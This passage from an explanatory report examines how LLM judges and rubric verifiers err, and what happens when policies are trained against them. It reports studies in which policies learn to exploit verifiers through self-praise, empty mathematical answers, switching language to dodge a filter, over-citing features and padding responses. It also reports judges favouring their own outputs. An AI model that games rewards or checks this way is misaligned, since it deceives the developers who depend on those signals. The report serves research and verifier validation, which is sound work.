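Decision models such as these read a response and all its criteria at once and return only probabilities. Perplexity built the Decider from Qwen3.8-27B by replacing its text-generating layer with one that outputs decisions. It also let parts of the model use the text both before and after each token.

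The same probabilities can lead to different verdicts, depending on how they are converted. Suppose a criterion about formatted headers has three levels, and the model gives "none" a probability of 0.40, "partial" 0.25 and "full" 0.35. The most probable level is "none". But if the levels count as 1, 2 and 3, their probability-weighted average is 0.40 + 0.50 + 1.05 = 1.95, which rounds to "partial". Rao and Callison-Burch tested both methods on graded criteria. For a yes-or-no criterion, they could check whether the probability of "yes" was at least 0.5.

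The probabilities also provide a measure of confidence. When the model picks the most probable of $K$ answers, its confidence is approximately

$$\frac{K p_{\max} - 1}{K - 1}$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability. In the example, this is (3 × 0.40 − 1)/2 = 0.10. It would be 0 if all the answers were equally likely and 1 if one answer had all the probability.

### Errors that the language models repeated

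From each of the seven sets with graded criteria, Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 errors on which each decision model was most confident, 84 errors in all. They then counted how many of the three language models' 252 verdicts on those pairs gave the same wrong answer.

| Decision model | Errors repeated | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

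The expected figures are high because they account for each language model's own habits. They measure how often the model gives the same wrong answer on other responses with the same criterion and human label. For instance, a model that places most essays a level too low will repeat many of Jev's low marks, even without any special similarity on a particular essay. These are still shared mistakes, so even at the expected 50%, a second judge would miss many errors.

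These are also the decision models' most confident errors, which the language models repeated more often than other errors. The language models repeated 58% to 68% of all Jev's errors on the graded sets, compared with an expected 27% to 54%.

The yes-or-no criteria of HealthBench are closer to most rubrics. Jev was right on 77% of them, and the language models repeated 55.8% of its errors, about twice the expected 27.5%. If a second judge were equally accurate and repeated Jev's errors at this rate, the formula above gives an 84% chance that a verdict they agree on is right. If their errors were independent, the chance would be 92%.

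More capable judges still repeated most of the same errors. The language models reasoning at high effort repeated 97.2% of Jev's most confident errors, and using each developer's more expensive model lowered the share only to 94.8%. The more expensive models also lowered the share of the Decider's most confident errors that were repeated, from 86.5% to 79.8%.

### Cascades and juries

A *cascade* is a cheaper way to use a second judge. The first judge assesses every criterion, and the system passes a verdict to the second judge only if the first judge's confidence falls below a threshold. The second judge's verdict is final on every pair it receives, so any gain over using the second judge alone must come from the pairs that the first judge keeps:

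$$\text{gain} = \text{share kept} \times (\text{first judge's accuracy} - \text{second judge's accuracy})$$

On HealthBench, Jev kept its own verdict on 270 of 406 pairs and passed the rest to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Jev was right on 86.3% of the pairs it kept, and Gemini would have been right on 83.3% of them. Across all 406 pairs, this was 2.0 points more accurate than using Gemini for every pair. Only Jev was right on 18 of the kept pairs and only Gemini on 10, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

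This was the largest gain over the best single judge in the main test. Under other settings, with the cheaper language models as the second judge, the largest gain was 2.7 points. Both figures are optimistic because Rao and Callison-Burch chose the thresholds on the same data they used to score the cascades. When they chose the threshold on half the data and tested it on the other half, the largest gain in the main test fell to 1.5 points.

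Adding a more expensive second judge once produced a gain of 3.7 points, but only because the expensive models did badly on that set. No such cascade beat the best judge at either price level by more than 1.7 points. Cascades that started with the Decider gained little because it was already the best single judge on six of the nine sets.

The savings were much larger. On six of the nine sets, a cascade that started with Jev and was meant to match the best language model cost 16% to 48% as much as that model and scored 0.2 to 1.8 points lower on held-out data. Shared errors help here because skipping the second judge doesn't reduce accuracy when it would have given the same answer.

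In a *jury*, several judges check every criterion, and the majority or middle verdict is used. In the same study, a jury of the three language models was never clearly more accurate than the best single judge, and on learners' essays it was 12.8 points worse. It also gave the same wrong answer as Jev on 82 of the 84 confident errors. In one dataset, Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. In another, the panel was right on 77.7% and its best member on 84.2%. Giving the more accurate judges more weight, or combining the votes with a standard statistical method, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent votes.

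But both studies used the labels to identify the best judge. A developer without labels can't do that, and a jury offers some protection against choosing a poor judge.

### Did the judges learn from the same data?

Shared training data is one possible cause, but developers seldom disclose what they trained on. Perplexity is a partial exception. According to Rao and Callison-Burch, the Decider's training data has 626,033 rows, including 530,103 from a public collection called tasksource. The training code also uses an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to label artificial examples, but Perplexity doesn't state how many.

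GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the three language models compared, is closely related to Sol. If Sol's labels were the main source of the shared errors, Luna should have repeated the Decider's confident errors more often than the other two did. Luna repeated 68 of the 84, Gemini 79 and DeepSeek 71. Without the learners' essays, where the pattern was unusual, the counts were 67, 68 and 67 out of 72. This is evidence against Sol's labels being the main source, but not against the possibility that all these models learned similar habits from similar text.

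The training data matters more for the Decider's score on HelpSteer2, a set of assistant replies that people rated for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The table shows how often each judge's rating exactly matched the human rating. The constant guess is the most common rating for each quality, regardless of the reply.

| Judge | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Decider | 63.1% |
| Constant guess | 60.0% |
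| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 54.6% |
| Jev | 48.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.2% |

Jev and all three language models matched the human ratings exactly less often than the constant guess did. The Decider matched them slightly more often, but the difference could be due to chance. Exact matches understate what the judges can do, because a constant guess can score well on them while giving every reply, good or bad, the same rating. On correctness, the Decider's weighted kappa with the human ratings was 0.49, compared with 0.18 to 0.30 for the language models and 0 for any constant guess.

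The Decider's training data includes HelpSteer2's labels for all four qualities. Perplexity's list of sources doesn't show whether that data included the replies in the test, but the model had at least learned how these raters used the scale. That helped because their correctness ratings follow overall helpfulness almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.94), which can't be inferred from the criterion alone. The Decider's lead on HelpSteer2 is therefore weak evidence that it would do well on a rubric it hadn't trained on.

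### Did the criteria leave something out?

A second explanation is that the human graders followed conventions that the written criteria omit. The judges would then all miss the same conventions because they all read the same criteria.

The clearest case is ELLIPSE, a set of essays by learners of English in grades 8 to 12. Level 3 for grammar is "Some errors in grammar and usage", with no number given for "some". Human raters trained on essays by such learners placed 25.4% of their ratings at the top two levels, while Jev and the three language models placed at most 4.2% there. Jev matched the human rating exactly only 13.4% of the time. Moving all its ratings up one level would raise that to 50.4%, close to the 51.4% exact agreement between human raters. Jev seems to have ordered the essays reasonably well but applied a stricter standard than the raters did.

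Two sets of chatbot replies were rated using the same written criterion for how engaging a reply is. Jev and the language models rated replies 0.73 to 1.03 levels too low on one set and at most 0.31 levels too low on the other, a difference that the wording alone can't explain. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters judged each reply against others in the same set.

Some of the shared errors occur because the judges read a criterion literally. One criterion required a reply to use a given fact well, but 18 of the replies had no fact to use. The human raters marked all 18 as met, while Jev marked 16 as not met and each language model did so for 12 or 13. Another criterion asked whether an answer was entirely accurate. Two of three raters gave the top level to an answer claiming that an SD card needs no power supply. All the judges gave it a lower level, which counted as an error only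 because the human label was wrong.

Noise in the labels may explain some of the shared errors, but it can't explain all of them. Of Jev's 72 most confident errors on the sets with several raters per pair, 62 were on pairs where the raters had disagreed. But random noise would put some labels too high and others too low, and 99.5% of Jev's errors on the essays were in the same direction. On HealthBench, physicians had been unanimous in 11 of the 12 cases where Jev made its most confident errors, and the language models still repeated Jev's error in 32 of 36 verdicts.

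The Decider's results on the essays also weaken omitted conventions as a general explanation. It read the same descriptions without any example essays, yet it matched the human rating far more often than any of the language models. When it averaged the levels, it matched the rating 51.0% of the time, almost as often as one rater matches the other. The Decider's disclosed training data doesn't mention these essays, and Rao and Callison-Burch can't explain the result. Still, a judge can come close to the raters' standard from these descriptions, perhaps because it learned from other human ratings.

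Rao and Callison-Burch proposed an experiment that could help separate these explanations, but did not run it. Untrained people would read the same criteria as the models. If they made the same errors, the wording of the criteria would be the likely cause. If their verdicts were closer to those of the trained raters, habits the models share would be a more likely cause.

### Judges and their own model family

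Shared errors are a particular problem when the judge and the model that wrote the response are related. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 models as both writers and judges. They compared each judge's false accepts on its own responses with its false accepts on other families' responses:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of own unmet criteria accepted}}{\text{share of other families' unmet criteria accepted}}$$

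A ratio of 1 means no bias, and a ratio of 2 means the judge is twice as likely to overlook a failure in its own work. The table gives the ratios for five of the judges. A program supplied the correct verdicts for IFEval's instructions and for LiveCodeBench, where each criterion is whether the code passes a particular test.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
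| gpt-oss-120b | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |

Most of the IFEval ratios are too uncertain to distinguish from 1, but the bias on code is clear for most judges. GPT-5's ratio of 20 is less worrying than it looks because the model judged 97% of the tests correctly and seldom accepted other models' failures. Models that code well also make mistakes that are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only cases of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups, while gpt-oss-120b's fell to about 1 in the hardest group.

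A model that misunderstands a problem when it writes code will probably misunderstand it again when it checks the code, even if it doesn't recognise the code as its own. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on questions with known answers, judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. The effect was often larger for models from the same developer as the judge. Recognition may still play a part, since Pombal and colleagues found more bias in judges that were better at identifying their own responses.

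On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points more than its general strictness would predict, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 more. The two Llama 4 models were harder on their own responses than on others. But the reference verdicts came from a majority vote of five models, not from physicians, so these figures measure only how each judge differed from other models.

Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges used five criteria to rank anonymous answers to medical questions. On average, they ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average includes answers the judge wrote itself, so it doesn't separate a preference for related models from a preference for the judge's own answers. Seven of the eight judges still favoured their own answers when they ranked without the criteria,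 so the criteria didn't cause the bias.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no sign that judges prefer their own answers. With a rubric, GPT-5.6 Luna gave its own answers an average of 0.874 and Claude Sonnet 5's answers 0.886, while the averages Sonnet gave the two models differed by 0.003. The study tested only one model per family and states that its result doesn't rule out the bias elsewhere. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites mixed findings. One study found that judges favoured other models in their family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Another tested 20 judges on equally good answers and found that eight favoured their own and nine favoured the other model's.

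The bias varies so much that a developer has to measure it for the particular judge, writer and task. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five judges from different families reduced the bias on IFEval but did not remove it. Meta's verifier and policy both started as Llama 4 Maverick. On code, Maverick was about a third more likely to accept its own failed responses than failed responses from other families, but on HealthBench it was less likely to. Neither result shows how the verifier would judge the policy's responses after Meta had trained one copy of Maverick to grade and another to produce responses the first would accept.

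## What happens when a model is trained against the verifier

Developers usually test a verifier on responses from existing models. Reinforcement learning then changes the responses the verifier has to judge, because the policy learns to produce more of whatever earns a reward, including work that the verifier wrongly accepts.

Suppose one response in a hundred has a flaw that the verifier always misses. On a fixed sample, this lowers the verifier's accuracy by only one percentage point. But during training, flawed responses earn the same reward as sound ones, so the policy may come to produce more of them. If half of its responses end up with the flaw, the verifier will be wrong about half of them, even though the verifier hasn't changed. In Meta's case, the flaw that became more common was the policy praising its own responses.

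A more accurate verifier can train a worse policy, as Xie and colleagues found with their probes. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small verifier that decides whether a policy's answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one. Its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. But the policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier reached a best average of 55.6 on six benchmarks, compared with 57.3 for the policy trained with the original. After about 450 training steps, the fine-tuned verifier's rewards surged, while GPT-4o approved fewer and fewer of the same responses. The policy had started to submit answers with no mathematical content, and the verifier accepted them.

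In the same setting, a policy did not exploit a verifier that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasons. Huang and colleagues suggest that text in a response can steer a verifier's written reasoning. Asking for reasons made judges more accurate on RubricEval, so the format that is more accurate on a fixed test may also be easier to exploit.

### Which flaws spread

A policy can exploit a flaw only if it sometimes produces it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine this with the verifier's false accepts in one number, which they call exposure:

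$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses in each training step (256 in their runs), $p$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that have the flaw, and $f$ is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. Suppose 4% of responses have flaw A and the judge accepts 60% of them, while 0.3% have flaw B and the judge accepts 90% of those. The judge then rewards flaw A about 6.1 times per step and flaw B only 0.7 times, so flaw A should spread first even though the judge is worse at catching flaw B.

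Lyu and colleagues trained policies on mathematics problems in 36 runs with seven judges. The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs. The first flaw to spread had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-accept rate in only six. The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict exploitation. Two of the judges were the ones Huang and colleagues had compared, and on hard problems the more accurate one was again easier to exploit. The policy exploited it in all three runs, and the less accurate one in one of three.

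Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so a reward is worth more when few of the others earn one. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share $q$ of the responses, each accepted response gets an advantage (the size of the push towards responses like it) of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

When pass/fail rewards are normalized by the mean and sample standard deviation of a group of eight responses, an accepted response has an advantage of 1.62 if the judge accepts two of the eight and 0.54 if it accepts six. A wrongly accepted response therefore has about three times as much influence on a problem the policy rarely solves as on one it usually solves.

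These runs don't show how often exploitation would start by itself. The flaws were extremely rare in the original policy, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, so Lyu and colleagues added examples of them to its fine-tuning data. Three runs without the added examples showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

Flaws also spread sooner when they tend to appear in good responses. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a rubric judge a known bias by adding 0.5 to its score whenever a response had a certain feature, such as self-praise, and also recorded the score without the bonus. In six of eight runs, the biased score kept rising while the unbiased one levelled off or fell. Features that were about as common in good responses as in bad ones took hold within roughly 70 to 120 steps. Two features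 that were much less common in good responses took more than 450 steps.

On the task itself, training with the unbiased judge raised a policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the judge that rewarded self-praise lowered it to 36.1. A benchmark judged by a model can miss such damage. After training on instruction-following prompts with the self-praise bonus, another policy fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on a strict test of instruction following, but rose from 10.3 to 10.5 on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses.

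### Why false accepts usually do more harm

Training a policy against a verifier makes the verifier's wrongful acceptances more common and its wrongful rejections rarer. The policy is rewarded when the verifier accepts a bad response, so it produces more like it. It gets no reward for a good response that the verifier rejects, and shifts towards other good responses that the verifier accepts.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of error on sums with decimals, where a program can compute the right answer. A verifier that rejected correct answers in a common format only slowed the models' learning. The models still improved even when the verifier rejected every answer in English, because one of the two learned to answer in Chinese and the other learned to write answers whose language the detection program misidentified.

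Verifiers that consistently accepted certain kinds of wrong answer did lasting damage. One accepted answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting almost everything, so the policy had little left to learn from, and the policy's true score levelled off too low. Another verifier accepted any response that contained a certain word. With one word the policy's true score levelled off again, and with a different word it fell almost to zero.

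Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by what else changes when the policy adopts the word. They measure this with the *conditional advantage*:

$$C = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{y \in S} A^*(y)$$

where $S$ is the set of responses that contain the word and $A^*(y)$ is how much better or worse response $y$ is than others to the same prompt, according to the correct verifier. If $C$ is positive, the word tends to come with good work, and rewarding it leaves most of that work intact. If $C$ is negative and the word is already common, the policy learns the bad work along with the word.

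The verifier's error rate at the start of training did not predict how good the resulting policy would be. When Egashira and colleagues restricted the "close enough" answers to one side of the correct value, the verifier made fewer false accepts at first, but the policy trained against it was worse.

False rejects can do more harm than this. The rule-based program that Huang and colleagues tested wrongly rejected about 14% of correct answers, and more often when a stronger model had written them. The policy trained on its verdicts alone finished 2.3 points behind the one that also had the original small verifier, and further training did not close the gap. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of random errors on school mathematics in which false rejects did more damage than false accepts. With a rubric, a false reject does little harm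 if the policy can satisfy the verifier by wording its response differently. But if the verifier rejects a criterion however the response meets it, the policy gets no reward for learning to meet it.

Random errors are much less dangerous than consistent ones. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model to write short Python programs and reversed all the test results for a group of responses with probability $p$. On average, this multiplies each response's advantage by $1 - 2p$, so at $p = 0.2$ the policy still moves in the right direction, with 60% of the original advantage. The model's average score stayed within one point of the error-free run at every rate up to 20%, was two points lower at 30%, and fell substantially at 40%.

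These errors fell on different responses each time, so the policy could not learn to cause them. Plesner and colleagues state that the experiment doesn't cover a verifier that always misjudges certain kinds of response. They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted the test results. The policy's best score was 0.900 with the real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each learned verifier was used in a single run.

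### A weak and a strong verifier

The most detailed study of this problem in rubric-based training is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own weighted rubric. One verifier supplied the rewards, and a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses with the same rubrics and instructions.

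Mahmoud and colleagues chose the verifiers by comparing several models' verdicts with the panel's majority verdicts on the untrained policy's responses. The table gives each model's false accepts and false rejects as percentages of all criteria.

| Verifier | Medicine: false accepts | Medicine: false rejects | Science: false accepts | Science: false rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
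| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

The strong verifier was gpt-oss-120b and the weak one was GPT-4o-mini. The weak verifier is more lenient than it appears from its percentages. The untrained policy met only about a quarter of the rubric by weight in medicine and 30% in science, so GPT-4o-mini accepted roughly 14% of the unmet criteria in medicine and 28% in science.

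Mahmoud and colleagues then measured how many of the policy's gains were false. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the verifier now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these, by weight, that all three judges on the panel reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w N J}{\sum w N}$$

For each criterion, $w$ is its weight, $N$ is 1 if the verifier has newly credited it and 0 otherwise, and $J$ is 1 if all three judges reject it and 0 otherwise.

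Suppose the verifier newly credits four criteria with weights 5, 3, 1 and 1. All three judges accept the first and reject the second and third. Two judges reject the fourth and one accepts it, so it doesn't count as exploited. The exploitation rate is (3 + 1)/(5 + 3 + 1 + 1) = 40%.

With the weak verifier, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the policy's newly gained credit had no support from any of the three judges. With the strong verifier, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The rate also rose by about 25 points for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions with the weak verifier.

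The 15% to 28% rate under the strong verifier can include false accepts that the policy didn't learn to cause, so it isn't the share of the policy's learning that was false. The policy writes a new response for each check, and the verifier may newly credit a criterion, sometimes wrongly, just because the wording has changed. Rewording is a harder way to explain the rise under the weak verifier, because the verifier and the method of counting stayed the same throughout.

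Training against the weak verifier still produced some improvement at first. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the verifier's reward kept rising. Scores on HealthBench, which was not used in training, also rose and then fell.

| Training step | HealthBench score, weak verifier | HealthBench score, strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
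| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

Mahmoud and colleagues write that the policy trained against the weak verifier lost 25% of its gain after the peak, but the loss calculated from their scores is about 19%.

Comparing the verifiers' verdicts with human labels would have given little warning of this. On a separate set of responses labelled by medical and science experts, GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 of 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, only four to six points below gpt-oss-120b's 80.2 and 80.1.

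The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on the same test, so they agreed with the experts about as well as the strong verifier did. The close match between the panel and gpt-oss-120b during training could therefore mean that the policy found few errors to exploit, or that it exploited errors the panel shares. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out shared errors. They call the exploitation rates a conservative lower bound because the judges must be unanimous, but the judges could all wrongly reject the same criterion.

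*Rubric Dropout* (2026), another study of reward hacking with rubrics, raises the further problem that a reference judge's errors may change as the policy changes. In Mahmoud and colleagues' test, experts labelled responses from GPT-4 models, not from the trained policies, so their labels can't show whether this happened.

### How the verifiers went wrong

GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation of the error for each of the 53,447 criteria that a verifier had credited but the whole panel had rejected. Mahmoud and colleagues grouped these explanations into three kinds of failure. The examples in the table are invented.

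| Failure | Share | Criterion | Response that the verifier wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Recommends measuring blood pressure at home and says how often | Recommends measuring it at home but doesn't say how often |
| Credits content that the response never states | 34.6% | States that antibiotics do not work against viruses | Says that a cold will clear up without antibiotics |
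| Accepts a loose match on the topic | 29.4% | Explains that ice floats because water expands as it freezes | Says that ice floats because it has air trapped inside |

The verifier's most common failure in the first group was checking one of two required elements and overlooking the other, even though its instructions were to return "met" only if a response satisfied every part of a criterion. Peng and colleagues had found the same tendency in leading models on fixed responses. Training seems mainly to make existing kinds of error more frequent rather than create new ones.

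The proportions of the three failures hardly changed during training and were similar for both verifiers, although the weak one made about seven times as many of these errors. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the failures are inherent in checking responses against rubrics, not peculiar to one model. That may be right, but both verifiers and the models that described and sorted the errors come from OpenAI. If the labelling models tended to give certain explanations for errors, that would also make the proportions look similar.

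### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

The exploitation rate needs three expensive judges. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs only the policy, which they call the *self-internalization gap*. It compares how the policy writes when it has the rubric with how it writes when it doesn't:

1. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten responses to each prompt.
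2. They calculate the average log-probability that the policy gives each token of these responses with the rubric still in the instructions.
3. They remove the rubric and calculate the same average for the same responses.
4. They subtract the average with the rubric from the average without it:

$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}$$

The gap is normally negative, because the policy assigns a lower probability to its own rubric-guided responses when the rubric is removed. If the averages are −1.3 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.4. If training raises the average without the rubric to −1.1 and leaves the average with it unchanged, the gap shrinks to −0.2. The policy has become more likely to write the kind of response without the rubric that it would write with it.

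Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. Two quantities that both improve during training often correlate strongly, so the timing is better evidence. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped closing midway through training, as the panel's reward stopped rising, but there was no indication of a problem in the verifier's reward. In all four runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward.

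The measure works only if the rubric-guided responses stay good, since the gap would also shrink if they got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in the two runs with the weak verifier, and the panel's scores for these responses stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Even before training, the policy scored 0.75 in medicine with the rubric, about twice the highest score it ever reached without the rubric.

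However, the gap measures progress towards the rubric, so it can't reveal a fault in the rubric itself. If the rubric doesn't penalise excessive length or false claims, a policy could close the gap completely and still write responses with those faults.

### When the rubric is the problem

To find faults in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three judges compare responses without it. The comparison was between the original model and the policy trained by the strong verifier, on 500 medical prompts. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

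This disagreement points to gaps in the rubric, like the one that would let a flawless verifier pass a list of invented trails. Better verification would not remove the disagreement, because the same strong judges gave both sets of verdicts.

Without the rubric, the judges also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
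| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The weighting of the rubrics is a likely explanation. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that reward a response for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was on criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way it could mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

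Results on HealthBench support this explanation. Criteria about avoiding errors and unwanted content carry 22.5% of the weight in its rubrics. On its prompts, the trained policy's overall rating was 0.24 points below the original model's, compared with 1.02 points on the first set. The prompts also differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the balance of criteria caused the smaller drop. Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence correlational and did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics.

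The size of the reversal also depends on the judges' instructions. They had no rubric for the particular question, but their general instructions were to rate conciseness and relevance and to put a long answer with several errors below a shorter accurate one. They rated factual correctness by the number of false claims, not the proportion, so a response with twice as many claims and the same error rate would get a lower rating.

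Meeting more of the "include this" criteria was associated with more false claims but not with a higher error rate. Counting false claims is reasonable in medicine, where a patient could act on any of them. But some readers may want the longer answer, and no physicians compared the two models' responses. The study gives good evidence that the rubrics didn't adequately account for length and errors, and weaker evidence that the trained policy was worse overall.

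Even by this standard, a better verifier reduced the decline. GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science after training with the weak verifier, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 after training with the strong one.

### Training alongside an exact checker

All these studies of rubrics get their reference verdicts from a language model. Arunkumar and colleagues avoided this by choosing a narrow task in which a program can calculate the true score of every response.

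The task is to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request from an AI agent. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features determined each decision. The program scores an explanation by the F1 between the features cited and the features that determined the decision, with small deductions for excessive length or the wrong decision. If two features determined a decision, an explanation that cites only those two scores 1. One that cites all ten has perfect recall but a precision of 0.2, so it scores 0.33.

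Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with this exact checker, and then with seven kinds of faulty verifier. In every run, the exact checker also scored the responses without affecting the rewards. The policy scored 0.731 before training. The table shows its true score on new examples after 150 steps, with two figures where there were two runs.

| Verifier used for the rewards | True score | Effect |
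|---|---|---|
| Exact checker | 0.838, 0.905 | Improved |
| Checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 | Exploited |
| Checks only whether the explanation cites the features that mattered | 0.692 | Exploited |
| Checks only whether the decision is right | 0.714 | Stopped learning |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 | Little harm |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | Weakened learning |
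| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 | Weakened learning |
| Uses access rules with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 | Little harm |
| Confuses similar features | 0.844, 0.806 | Little harm |
| Uses a language model to identify the cited features | 0.865 | Little harm |

The policy learned to exploit the two verifiers that had no penalty for citing too much by listing more features than it needed. One of these verifiers gave it an average score of 0.940 on new examples, while the policy's true score was 0.667. The explanations did not get longer in words, so a developer who tracked only their length would have missed the change. The rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' study created a similar incentive, since they mostly rewarded responses for including content.

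The verifier that checked only the decision failed for a different reason. Almost every response gave the right decision and got the same reward, so in 137 of the 150 steps the policy had no differences in reward to learn from.

A verifier could also give inaccurate scores without doing much harm. The verifier with a missing rule scored explanations far too low, but it usually still gave the better of two explanations the higher score. The training method compares responses with one another, so their ranking matters more than their exact scores.

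Random misreading did more damage here than in the programming study by Plesner and colleagues. One reason is that with a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features, the verifier misreads at least one in about 80% of explanations ($1 - 0.85^{10}$). At a rate of 30%, the policy did as badly as with the verifiers it had exploited, so errors can ruin a training run even when the policy can't exploit them.

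Verifiers that scored responses too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low, for the same amount of error in ranking responses. A second set of runs with different software gave a ratio of 3.2, but with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The finding that scoring too high does more damage seems fairly reliable, but the estimate of how much more does not.

Arunkumar and colleagues ran ten more tests of the verifier that checks only for sufficient features, using two small models. In all ten, the policy did worse with this verifier than with the exact checker, and in seven the difference was more than two standard errors. But the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the smaller loss.

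The result for the language model is encouraging but narrow. It comes from one run, and the model only had to identify which features an explanation mentioned, while a program decided whether those features mattered. Judging whether medical advice is suitably cautious leaves much more room for a consistent error that a policy could learn to exploit. No policy in the experiments had more than 4 billion parameters. Arunkumar and colleagues also tried training on nine of the 14 sets of real access rules they had collected, but the task was so easy that the policy had little to learn, and they could not measure any damage.

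## Validating a verifier before and during use

A developer who plans to train a policy on a verifier's verdicts needs to know how often the verifier will be wrong about that policy's responses. A published benchmark score doesn't show this. The following procedure measures it:

1. Split the labelled data by prompt.
2. Have people label responses from the policy that the verifier will train.
3. Fix the acceptance rule before anyone sees the results.
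4. Report false accepts separately from false rejects.
5. Label new responses as the policy changes.

All the responses to a prompt should go into the same part of the data because they share a rubric. If some lists of hikes written for one prompt were in the verifier's training data and others in its test data, the verifier could learn that most of them fail the criterion on headers, and score well without checking. Developers who tune a judge's instructions or a cut-off need a third part of the data for this, since tuning on the test data inflates the test score.

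The labelled responses should come from the policy because a verifier that is accurate on one model's writing may be less accurate on another's. Xie and colleagues trained a probe that lost about nine points of macro-F1 when they added responses from two other model families.

Fixing the rule in advance matters because the same verifier can look better on one measure than on another. The selective verifier in the earlier example has an accuracy of 88% but a kappa of 0.59. A team that chooses its measure after seeing the results can probably find one that its verifier passes.

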